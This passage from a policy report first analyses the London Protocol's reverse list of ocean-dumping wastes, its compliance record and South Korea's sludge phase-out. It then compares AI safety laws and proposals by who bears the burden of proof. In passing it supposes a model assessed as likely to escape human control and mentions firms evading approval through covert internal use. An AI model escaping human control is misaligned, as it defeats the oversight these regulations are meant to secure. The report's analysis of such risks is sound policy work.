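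Strangely, the annex requires this review for a ban but not for the wastes it lists. Sewage sludge could stay on the list for decades without anyone having to show that it still belonged there. A precautionary approach would require the review for permitted wastes instead, because a mistaken permission usually does more harm to the sea than a mistaken ban. The reason for the clause is probably political, in that a promise to look at the science again made the ban easier to accept for governments that doubted the case for it.

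### Does the list change too slowly or too easily?

The list can change quickly. Both amendments to it took effect about 100 days after adoption, and one allowed a form of seabed disposal that is hard to reverse. That was probably a reasonable decision, given the alternative and the need for a permit in each case. But the parties adopted it at their first meeting, so the two-thirds rule is not much of an obstacle to a change that many governments want.

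The Protocol's articles change too slowly. This matters most for activities outside the definition of dumping, because the reverse list gives no protection against them while governments negotiate. Dumping a new kind of waste stays illegal during the years it takes to agree on a rule, but a new geoengineering technique may be legal in that time, or at least nobody can say with confidence that it isn't.

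The time taken to change the Protocol has had little to do with the danger involved. Allowing carbon dioxide to be stored under the seabed required a new line in an annex and took a few months. Allowing the same gas to be exported to a neighbouring country for the same kind of storage required amending an article, and the parties needed ten years to find a way round the delay.

Article 3.4 lets any party set stricter rules than the Protocol requires, so a country can restrict geoengineering in its own waters and on its own ships without waiting for the other parties. An exporter of carbon dioxide could not act alone, which may be why the parties found a shortcut for exports and not for geoengineering. But a national ban doesn't stop a company from moving its trial to another country, and the countries that welcome such trials have the least reason to accept the amendment.

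The drafters could have avoided some of the delay by putting the definition of dumping in an annex too, so that extensions would bind every party that did not object within 100 days. Governments would probably have refused, because by staying silent they would have committed themselves to regulating industries that did not exist when they joined.

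## Has the Protocol reduced dumping, and do governments comply?

The Protocol has probably reduced dumping a little. Most of the large falls came before it took effect in 2006, and ports in the north-east Atlantic dump about as much dredged material as they did twenty years ago. Compliance is harder to judge because about half of the governments bound by either treaty filed no report on their dumping for 2018 to 2022.

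### What ships still dump

Both treaties require governments to report each year on the permits they issue. The Utrecht chapter *Ocean Dumping* found that most of those permits are for dredged material.

Simcock and Wang (2016) reviewed the 38 national reports for 2010 in *Solid Waste Disposal*, a chapter of a United Nations assessment of the oceans. Dredged material appeared in 35 of the reports, and Belgium alone dumped 52 million tons of it. Six countries dumped a total of about 100,000 tons of fish waste. Only two countries reported sewage sludge or animal slurry. South Korea reported 556,534 tons and Australia at most 20,000 litres. The rest was rock, gravel, spoilt cargoes of wheat and rice, molasses waste, and a few ships and platforms.

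Simcock and Wang concluded that dumping by the countries that report is now a minor problem for the sea, except for dredged material. Dredged material can smother seabed life and release old contaminants into the water. The harm depends largely on the site, since animals on a sandy bottom with strong tides are used to moving sediment.

World totals for dumping are a poor guide to trends. If Belgium alone doesn't report, dumping appears to fall by about 50 million tons. Reports also tend to give the amounts permitted, which are often larger than the amounts dumped.

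The records for the north-east Atlantic are more useful. OSPAR found that the amount of dredged material had been fairly stable for about 20 years. The reverse list allows permits for dredged material, and ports have to keep their channels open, so this isn't a failure of the list. A better test is whether the material has become cleaner. The load of tributyltin, the chemical from ship paint, has fallen, but OSPAR saw no trend in the loads of other contaminants. Separate restrictions on the paint probably explain the fall better than dumping permits do. There may also be little room for improvement, because many contaminants in much of the material are already at or near natural levels.

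### The falls that came before the Protocol

By the time governments adopted the Protocol in November 1996, the Convention already banned the three practices that had caused the most alarm.

Countries had dumped radioactive waste at sea since at least 1946. According to Simcock and Wang, 14 of them used more than 80 sites and disposed of waste containing about 85,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity. The parties agreed a voluntary moratorium in 1983, and the last authorised disposal appears to have been in 1993, the year they adopted a binding ban. A ban on incineration at sea took effect in 1994, after the parties had asked each other in 1988 to minimise it. A ban on dumping industrial waste followed at the end of 1995. Because all three bans predate the 1996 Protocol, its reverse list did not end these practices, though it may help to prevent their return.

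The Protocol's effect on sewage sludge dumping is less clear. New York City began dumping sludge at sea in 1924 and stopped in 1992 under political pressure, according to Chung, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2020) in *Overview of the Policies for Phasing Out Ocean Dumping of Sewage Sludge*. The United States has never joined the Protocol. In the north-east Atlantic, the regional treaty has banned sludge dumping since 1998, according to OSPAR's *Dredging & Dumping*. Chung and colleagues write that most of the Protocol's parties had banned the practice before 2000.

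For most countries, the Protocol confirmed a decision they had already made. Some of these governments could have acted in anticipation of the Protocol, whose negotiators were already arguing about sludge in 1995, but the European phase-out was under way by 1990, before anyone had drafted a reverse list.

### South Korea's sludge

South Korea is a better test because its dumping peaked around the time the Protocol took effect. Companies there began dumping organic waste such as molasses in 1987. The government added sewage sludge in 1993, the year it joined the Convention. By 2005 the country was dumping more than 20 times as much waste as in 1987, according to *The Republic of Korea's experience with an ocean dumping management system* (2023).

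Rules meant to protect rivers and landfills caused much of this growth by making the sea the easiest place to put waste. In 1997 the environment ministry announced a ban on burying untreated sewage sludge in landfills, where it made the ground unstable and gave off gas. The ban took effect in 2003 according to one of the two Korean papers and in 2006 according to the other. Residents also opposed new incinerators and landfills near their homes, and dumping cost about half as much as incineration. From 2002, livestock farms that sent all their liquid waste out to sea didn't have to install treatment equipment.

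Chromium, cadmium and lead built up in the sediment at the dump sites, and the communities of animals on the seabed changed. Chung and colleagues describe the public reaction as a "major social crisis". In March 2006 the cabinet approved a plan to halve the dumping of municipal sludge by 2011.

The oceans ministry charged companies for dumping, with higher fees for dirtier sludge. It tested sludge from more than a hundred treatment plants to set the levels in a national Action List. From 2008, sludge also had to pass toxicity tests on luminous bacteria and amphipods, and a company whose sludge failed had to deal with it on land. The failure rate rose as the programme went on.

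Enforcement was a problem at first. Some crews emptied their holds before reaching the designated site, to save on transport. The authorities detected 188 violations of the dumping rules between 2005 and 2007. Since 2008 every waste vessel has carried a tracking device that lets the coast guard follow its route.

Chung and colleagues give these volumes:

| Year | Million cubic metres | Policy at the time |
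|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0.01 | First dumping of sewage sludge |
| 2006 | 8.81 | Cabinet approves the reduction plan |
| 2011 | 3.97 | Deadline for halving the 2006 amount |
| 2012 | 2.02 | Ban on municipal sewage sludge and livestock manure |
| 2013 | 0.90 | Ban on liquid from food waste |
| 2014 | 0.35 | Sludge from industrial wastewater allowed only as an exception |
| 2015 | 0.15 | Same exception |
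| 2016 | 0 | Ban on all sludge |

The downward trend is clear, but it is unclear what the figures count. The paper labels those up to 2011 as municipal sewage sludge and the later ones as sludge of all kinds. Yet for 2010, when the Korean series was still above 3.97 million cubic metres, the country reported only 556,534 tons of sewage sludge and slurry under the treaties. Either that report left out a great deal or, as seems more likely, the Korean series includes a lot of other organic waste.

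After banning the dumping of sludge, the government had to change other laws so that the sludge could be used or disposed of in other ways. From 2008, power stations could burn it in place of coal, for up to 5 per cent of their fuel. Later rules let companies use it in cement kilns, as cover for landfills and as soil on bare slopes, and let golf courses spread compost made from manure. In 2009, farms lost their exemption from installing treatment equipment. Households began to pay for food waste by volume, which gave them a reason to produce less of it.

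Companies that produced the waste complained of high costs and a shortage of treatment plants. Companies that owned the dumping vessels faced bankruptcy and wanted compensation. Fishers and land treatment companies wanted a ban. The ministry set a separate deadline for each kind of waste, several years ahead. This presumably made the bans easier to accept, and it gave the dumping companies several more years of business.

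### Was it the Protocol or domestic politics?

South Korea joined the Protocol in January 2009, almost three years after its cabinet approved the plan, so its duties under the Protocol cannot have started the decline, though its wish to join could have. The ministry wrote the plan partly to prepare for membership, and the cabinet approved it the month the Protocol took effect. According to the 2023 paper, the ministry saw compliance with the Protocol as essential for limiting dumping.

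Sewage sludge was on the reverse list until 2023, which is a serious difficulty for this account. South Korea banned sludge dumping while the Protocol still let it issue permits. If the Protocol influenced the ban, it did so through the assessment of alternatives, the Action List and the embarrassment of being one of the last countries to dump sludge, and hardly at all through the reverse list itself.

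The list did affect another waste. When South Korea joined, it declared an exception for bauxite residue, the mud left from refining aluminium ore. In the declaration, which is in the Dutch government's treaty database, South Korea said it needed to keep the option of dumping this mud until the end of 2015 and would "under no circumstances" permit it after that. It also promised to monitor the effects and report them to the other parties. This seems to be an effect of the reverse list, since a government that wanted to keep dumping an unlisted waste had to ask for time publicly and commit to an end date.

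The Korean case also shows that officials can widen a reverse list by reading its categories broadly. They managed four kinds of waste as "sewage sludge", including the liquid from food waste and the sludge from industrial wastewater plants. Some of the industrial sludge came from plants near leather factories and was rich in chromium. This sludge was arguably closer to the industrial waste that the Convention had banned from 1996.

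Both papers have authors from the Korea Institute of Ocean Science and Technology, which monitored the dump sites and advised the government. The earlier paper also builds on a report that the institute wrote for the treaty's office. These ties give the authors some reason to be generous to the Protocol. Even so, their account of the scandal, the landfill ban and the angry fishers points mainly to domestic causes. Most plausibly, the public wanted the dumping to stop, and the Protocol gave the ministry a method, a timetable and an argument to use against other ministries. South Korea would probably have stopped without the Protocol, but perhaps later.

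South Korea's ban may also have influenced the Protocol. According to the 2023 paper, the ban sped up the removal of sewage sludge from the list in 2022. That is believable, because South Korea had been one of the last countries to dump large amounts of sludge and no longer had a reason to object.

### Who has joined

Half of the 26 states needed to bring the Protocol into force had consented by the end of 2000, but getting the rest took more than five more years. Mexico became the twenty-sixth on 22 February 2006, and the Protocol took effect 30 days later.

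The Protocol's membership has grown slowly. It had 47 parties in 2016, when IMO marked its twentieth anniversary by urging more governments to ratify it. It now has 56, after Croatia joined in 2025, an increase of about one state a year. The Convention has 87 parties, the same number as in 2014. In late 2024, when the Protocol had 55 parties, 101 states belonged to at least one of the two treaties, with 46 only in the Convention and 14 only in the Protocol.

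The United States, Brazil and Argentina signed the Protocol but have not ratified it. Russia, India and Indonesia never signed. Simcock and Wang noted that some of the world's 20 largest economies belonged to none of the global or regional treaties on dumping, and that nobody knew how far those states followed their own similar rules. South Africa's delegates told the 2024 meeting that only 16 of the more than 30 coastal states on the African mainland had joined either the Protocol or the 1972 London Convention.

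Cost and capacity probably explain more of this than opposition does. A government needs a statute, a permitting office and access to a laboratory before it can comply. Thailand, which was preparing to join in 2024, asked for a workshop on how to assess waste and set up a permit system.

The drafters tried to help some new parties by giving them a transitional period under Article 26. In the text held by i-law, the period can't last more than five years, and the state must bring a timetable for full compliance and any requests for technical help to the first meeting after it joins. During the period, it must forbid all dumping without a permit and use its "best efforts" to bring its permits into line with Annex 2. It is sensible to require permits first, because a country with no permit system can't apply a reverse list.

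South Korea's exception for bauxite residue ran for nearly seven years, longer than Article 26 allows. The Dutch database lists no objection from any other party. Other governments seem to have preferred having South Korea in the Protocol with an exception to having it outside with none of the obligations.

### Who reports

By the time of the 2024 meeting, 42 parties had filed a dumping report for 2021, according to the London Convention/London Protocol minutes. Of these, 32 belonged to the Protocol and 10 only to the Convention. Based on 2024 membership, that is about 58 per cent of Protocol parties and 22 per cent of Convention-only parties. For 2022 the total was 30, though the breakdown in the minutes adds up to only 26.

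Late reports will raise these figures a little, since reports for a given year can take four years to come in. But the long-term record is also poor. Half of the parties, 51 in all, filed nothing for the five years from 2018 to 2022. Simcock and Wang put reporting by Protocol parties above 75 per cent in the years around 2010, so the rate seems to have fallen as more states joined.

Some of the states that didn't report are landlocked, and others may have issued no permits. They are still supposed to file a report saying so, and without one nobody can tell whether a country dumps nothing or just doesn't track its dumping. All but 13 of the 51 had named a contact person, so IMO usually knows whom to ask.

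Protocol parties report more often than the others, but joining the Protocol may not be the reason. States with a working permit office are more likely both to join and to report. The United States, which is outside the Protocol, told the 2024 meeting that it files its reports on time every year.

Missing permits are harder to notice than missing reports. At the 2024 meeting, Greenpeace asked whether anyone had reported the disposal of the remains of the *Wakashio*, a Panamanian-flagged ship with a Japanese operator, in Mauritian waters. Japan answered that when waste is loaded in a country outside the treaties, the dumping vessel's flag state must issue the permit, and that vessel did not fly Japan's flag. The minutes contain no answer from any other government.

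### The compliance group

The Protocol's parties set up a compliance mechanism in 2007. Its main body is a compliance group with up to three members from each of the five UN regions. In 2024 the group had ten members, none from Eastern Europe. It meets for two days a year to consider complaints that a party has broken the rules, review the dumping reports and advise states that are struggling to comply. The parties' annual meeting decides whether to approve its recommendations.

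At its sixteenth session, in October 2024, the group had no complaints to consider. IMO had also received no forms from governments reporting suspected illegal dumping since the group's previous session. This is weak evidence of compliance, because half the parties do not report and governments therefore have limited knowledge of what the others are doing. Governments may also be reluctant to accuse each other, particularly when the likely result is only a recommendation.

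The group therefore spent most of its time on why states don't report. It blamed a lack of staff, money and experience, as well as language barriers. Its attempts to reach these governments remotely had failed, so it planned to talk to their delegates in person during coffee breaks. This friendly approach is probably right for a small administration that has never issued a permit, but it would do little about a capable government that preferred not to comply.

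The group also will not settle what the treaty means. When one member argued that the release of treated water at Fukushima could count as dumping, the group replied that deciding the Protocol's scope was not its job. It did note that parties were applying the dumping ban to geoengineering in different ways, and suggested that the annual meeting might want to clarify the matter.

### Where the waste went instead

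Less dumping helps the environment only if the waste does less harm elsewhere. Simcock and Wang trace the first dumping treaties to the 1960s, when new limits on landfills and on discharges into rivers pushed companies to look for other outlets, including the sea. The same thing happened on a larger scale in South Korea after 1997. When the country stopped dumping at sea as well, most of the waste had to go back to land.

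Some of the sludge then replaced coal or fertiliser, which is a gain. But burning sludge releases part of its contents into the air, and spreading it on soil leaves its metals in the ground. To judge the Korean policy fairly, one would have to subtract that damage from the benefit at sea.

The treaty reports don't show what happened to waste that is no longer dumped under permit. If a country's permits fall by a million tonnes, its factories may have produced less waste, treated it, buried it, piped it into the sea from the shore or paid a crew to dump it illegally. The drafters hoped for only the first two. The 188 Korean violations came from an industry that the authorities were watching fairly closely, and tracking devices on registered vessels can't detect dumping from unregistered vessels or discharges from pipes.

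The old waste also stays where it is. South Korea's dump sites lie under 80 to 1,000 metres of water, too deep and too far out to dredge. In 2016 the ministry began covering some of the contaminated sediment with dredged material from the coast. Three years later, chromium in the covered area was lower than at a comparison site outside the dumping ground, but two stations in the uncovered part were still above the level at which harm may begin. Because ships brought the cover material out to sea, the clean-up could be counted as more dumping if only tonnes are measured.

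### What a comparison could show

The natural way to isolate the Protocol's effect is to compare states that joined with similar states that did not. In an invented example, one country joins and its dumping falls from 10 million tonnes a year to 4 million, while dumping by a similar country outside the Protocol falls from 10 million to 6 million over the same years. The first country cut its dumping by 6 million tonnes a year, but it would probably have cut 4 million anyway, so the Protocol's share is 2 million.

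The data for this comparison are weakest for states outside the Protocol. Only about a fifth of the states that belong to the Convention alone report in a given year, and states outside both treaties have no duty to report under either. Dredged material would also obscure any effect of the Protocol, because its volume depends on storms, trade and the size of ships. A better comparison would use the other wastes, or the contaminants in the dredged material.

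States also choose when to join, and some join only once they have little left to change. When Finland ratified in 2017, it notified IMO that it had already prohibited dumping anything on the reverse list except dredged material. Peru ruled out sewage sludge, fish waste and carbon dioxide when it joined in 2018. A simple comparison would make the Protocol appear responsible for low dumping in both countries, although membership may have changed very little in either.

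The United States is not a party to the Protocol but, according to EPA, already follows most of it. If it dumps no more than the parties do, that could mean either that the rules don't work or that they work just as well for a country that adopts them without joining.

South Korea joined the Protocol in 2009, but its dumping had been falling since 2006, partly because the government was preparing to join. A study comparing the year before accession with the year after would miss most of the decline that the Protocol might have caused.

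## Which laws and proposals ask AI developers to show safety first?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires an AI developer to prove a general-purpose model safe before training or releasing it. Several proposals since 2023 would require this. The laws that have passed mostly require the largest developers to assess their own models and publish some of the results. In 2026 the US government held back models made by two companies, case by case and without a published standard.

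### What has to come first

AI laws and proposals differ in what has to happen before a developer can go ahead:

- Under a ban that lifts on proof, nobody may build a certain kind of system until scientists, governments or the public accept that it can be done safely.
- Under approval regulation, also called licensing, a developer may go ahead once a regulator has accepted evidence about its particular system.
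- Under a duty to assess and publish, the developer tests its own system, discloses the results and decides for itself.
- Under a power to intervene, the developer needs no permission, but a government can stop a system that has done harm or seems about to.

Bans and licences put the burden of proof on the developer, because the system stays illegal while doubt remains. A duty to publish makes the developer produce evidence, but an inconclusive result doesn't stop the release. A power to intervene leaves the burden with the government. Many laws combine these approaches, so one law can treat the same developer differently at different stages.

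### Training, internal use and release

Permission before training and permission before release are separate requirements that depend on different evidence. Before training, there is no model to test, so a regulator has to rely on forecasts, results from smaller models, and the developer's plans for keeping the new model secure. Before release, the regulator can test the model itself, but by then thieves could copy it and the company's staff may already be using it.

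A late refusal is also more expensive. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million and expected it to reach $1 billion by 2027. A developer that has spent that much will press harder for approval than one that has only a plan.

Internal use falls between the two stages, and rules about release often don't cover it. If a law defines release as giving outsiders access, a company can run a powerful model throughout its own business without permission. Salvador lists covert internal use among the ways a firm could evade an approval system.

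Most proposals decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, and most American bills start at 10²⁶. These rules largely leave developers below the threshold alone, so they name what they restrict and permit the rest, whereas the Protocol prohibits dumping anything that isn't on its reverse list.

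### Proposals for licensing and affirmative safety

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out options for regulating "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, and that companies can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available.

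They wanted developers to assess each model's risks, let outside experts check the work, and use the results to decide whether to release the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. To enforce this, a government could empower an authority to punish breaches, or it could license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The choice affects the burden of proof, because an authority that punishes breaches has to find one first, while a licensing office can withhold the licence.

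*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, was much firmer. It proposed two computation thresholds. Above the higher one, initially 10²⁴ operations, only a single international institution could train models. Between the two, a company could not build a system, or later release it, without first giving a regulator "affirmative evidence" that it was keeping the risk of human extinction acceptably low. Government inspectors would verify the tests. Miotti called this "gating critical experiments".

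Miotti mainly criticized the responsible scaling policy, a voluntary plan in which a company promises stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. In Miotti's view, such a policy treats a model as safe until an auditor shows otherwise. This fairly describes where the burden of proof falls when a test is inconclusive, although a company could write a stricter policy.

Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, so the proposal's middle tier would at first work as a ban. The higher threshold has also become more drastic with time, and is a hundredth of the computation at which most American bills now begin to apply.

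In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a procedure. The regulator lists categories of risk and sets a threshold for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, the developer must show that its activities keep every risk below the threshold set for it. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major biological weapons risk and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

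This proposal separates the burden of proof from the standard of proof more clearly than most. The developer carries the burden in every category, and the regulator can vary the standard. But the illustrative figures have no time period or number of models attached. If 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, a hundred models at the limit together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If it applies to the whole industry, each developer's limit would have to be far lower. A real rule would have to settle this, because the difference could decide whether a developer passes.

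Salvador's proposal is the most detailed on procedure and borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning a model above a large computation threshold would go through these steps:

1. Before training, it applies for a Training Authorization, giving the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and proof of agreed security measures.
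2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator certifies it and specifies the conditions under which the developer may release it.
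5. After release, the developer keeps up the required safety measures, and the regulator can order a recall.

The model stays off the market if the evidence for any requirement is missing. Salvador admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements, or reliable experiments for each.

Salvador's history of drug regulation shows that the deadline matters too. Under the American law of 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to deny approval. A drug could therefore reach the market because the agency was too slow or understaffed to act in time. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. An approval law for AI would need to specify what happens if the regulator runs out of time.

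### California's positive safety determination

California's SB 1047 came closest to requiring a safety finding before training, though its requirements were weaker than its wording suggested. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The original text, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to determine, before training a model above 10²⁶ operations or with similar abilities, whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about that model.

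To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to create weapons that cause mass casualties, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and account for later modifications by other people. It then certified the finding, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

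This standard of proof was demanding, but the developer applied it to itself, and the Division did not have to approve the result. As a shortcut, the developer could rely on its model being weaker, on all the relevant benchmarks, than another model that already had a positive determination or plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the developer first had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. It had to hold off training only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model, and a similar rule applied before commercial release. The state attorney general could sue for a breach only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public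 safety.

In a doubtful case, then, the developer faced extra duties rather than a refusal. The bill reversed the burden of proof only for exemption from those duties, not for training or releasing a model. Accounts that say the early draft required developers to prove safety before training overstate it.

By April 2024 the idea was weaker still. The California Legislature's amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) turned the positive safety determination into a "limited duty exemption" and would "authorize" developers to seek it instead of requiring them to consider it. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a bill that would require safety protocols before training, risk assessments and safeguards before release, and outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September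 2024.

### Bans, treaties and bills since 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on developers. But the statement names no authority to judge the evidence, and no company could lift the ban by presenting evidence about its own model. Lifting the ban would be more like amending the Protocol's reverse list than applying for a dumping permit.

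Draft treaties make the prohibition more concrete by limiting the computation used in training. Miotti drafted one in 2023 to establish the global moratorium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published another in November 2025 that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller runs. Training above such a limit would be illegal however good the developer's evidence of safety, just as an owner can't get a permit to dump unlisted waste by proving it harmless.

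US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until they cooperate with testing by the Department of Energy. On request, developers would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

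The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so a developer could take part, receive a report that its model was likely to escape human control, and lawfully release it anyway. "Deploy" means giving access to people outside the company, so internal use would need no permission. The bill reverses the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion. It requires the department to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, within 360 days.

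The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 explicitly places the burden of persuasion on the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their risk controls are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much like the one for a dumping permit.

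Under the bill, a poor assessment would not by itself stop a release. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless renewed on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order", so the developer would win if the evidence were evenly balanced.

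Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says the bill would require the most powerful systems to remain capable of being shut down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. This too is a power to intervene. The FRONTIER Act went to committee when it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Congress has passed neither bill.

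The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who judges the evidence | Stage | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating critical experiments (2023) | Regulator, with government inspectors | Training and release | The developer must stop |
| Affirmative safety (2024) | Regulator | Development and release | The developer must stop |
| Approval regulation (2024) | Regulator | Training and release | The developer must stop |
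| SB 1047 as introduced (2024) | The developer | Training and release | The developer takes on more duties, and must stop only if an unreasonable risk remains |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy, without a pass mark | Release | The developer may go ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Outside assessor, then the Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and release | The developer may go ahead |

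Legislators have thus moved away from the researchers' proposals of 2023 and 2024, at least on who should win a doubtful case.

### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act resembles the three tiers of the 1972 Convention more than the reverse list. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It requires companies to complete a conformity assessment before they sell AI for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself. This requirement takes effect later than the Act's other rules. Most other AI systems face few duties or none.

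General-purpose models have separate rules. When a model passes 10²⁵ operations, its developer must notify the European Commission, and the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer may argue that it does not, but the presumption stands unless the arguments convince the Commission, so the developer carries the burden of proof on this point.

But a developer that loses the argument only takes on more duties. It must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to train or release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to justify intervening.

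A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, goes a little further. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft that would have companies set out when development and deployment "will not proceed" because safeguards are insufficient. Companies that sign the final version of July 2025 commit to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Commission can check their reasoning afterwards.

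China comes closer to requiring permission before public release. Companies there must register many public AI services and submit safety assessments. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that warns against similar vetting in the United States, argues that officials have turned registration into licensing and can veto both products and their content. The institute is criticising American policy, so its account is weak evidence of how Chinese officials handle doubtful cases. Much of the vetting also concerns political content, so passing it doesn't show that a model is safe in other respects.

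### California's and New York's laws

The duty to publish began as a voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, according to Raman and colleagues. Raman and colleagues recommend affirmative safety, with margins for error, but the American states made publication compulsory.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, send California summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, and report serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

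No official has to approve the framework or the model, but the duty to comply turns a company's own promise into a legal obligation. If the framework forbids release until certain tests show low risk, the company has put the burden of proof on itself, and the state can enforce it. If the framework allows release until a test shows danger, the state enforces that rule instead. A company that wants flexibility therefore has a reason to write a vague framework.

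The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a firmer rule, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the developer would still have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to prove a breach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that replaced much of it with duties similar to California's. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

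Neither law reverses the burden of proof for training or release, but their approach is spreading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the two laws and a similar bill in Illinois.

### A voluntary framework in Washington

President Trump signed the White House's executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order is much milder than that. It sets up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".

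Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. The order doesn't require developers to show that the model is safe, and those that take part don't have to wait for a favourable result.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section to require licences, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. This is narrower than the reading by Tech Policy Press, which takes the provision to forbid an FDA for AI.

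Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models became available again on 1 July.

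OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Is this licensing in practice?

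Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He made the case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and again in the legal publication Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), which focuses on what the government has not disclosed. Because Conner wrote both articles, they do not independently confirm each other.

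Others reached a similar view from different starting points. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" as early as June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and "post-hoc", because the government acted against Anthropic only after the model was public.

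Salvador supported them in 2024 by arguing that any regulator that can force a recall also has de facto control over releases. A company that has seen a rival lose its best product for nearly three weeks has good reason to ask before releasing its own, even if the order describes asking as voluntary.

OpenAI bore the practical burden of proof, since its broad launch waited twelve days for the government's agreement. But this differs from the approval regulation that researchers have proposed. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether the government cleared GPT-5.6 because the evidence was good or for some other reason. No public rule determines whether a developer may launch if the next test is inconclusive.

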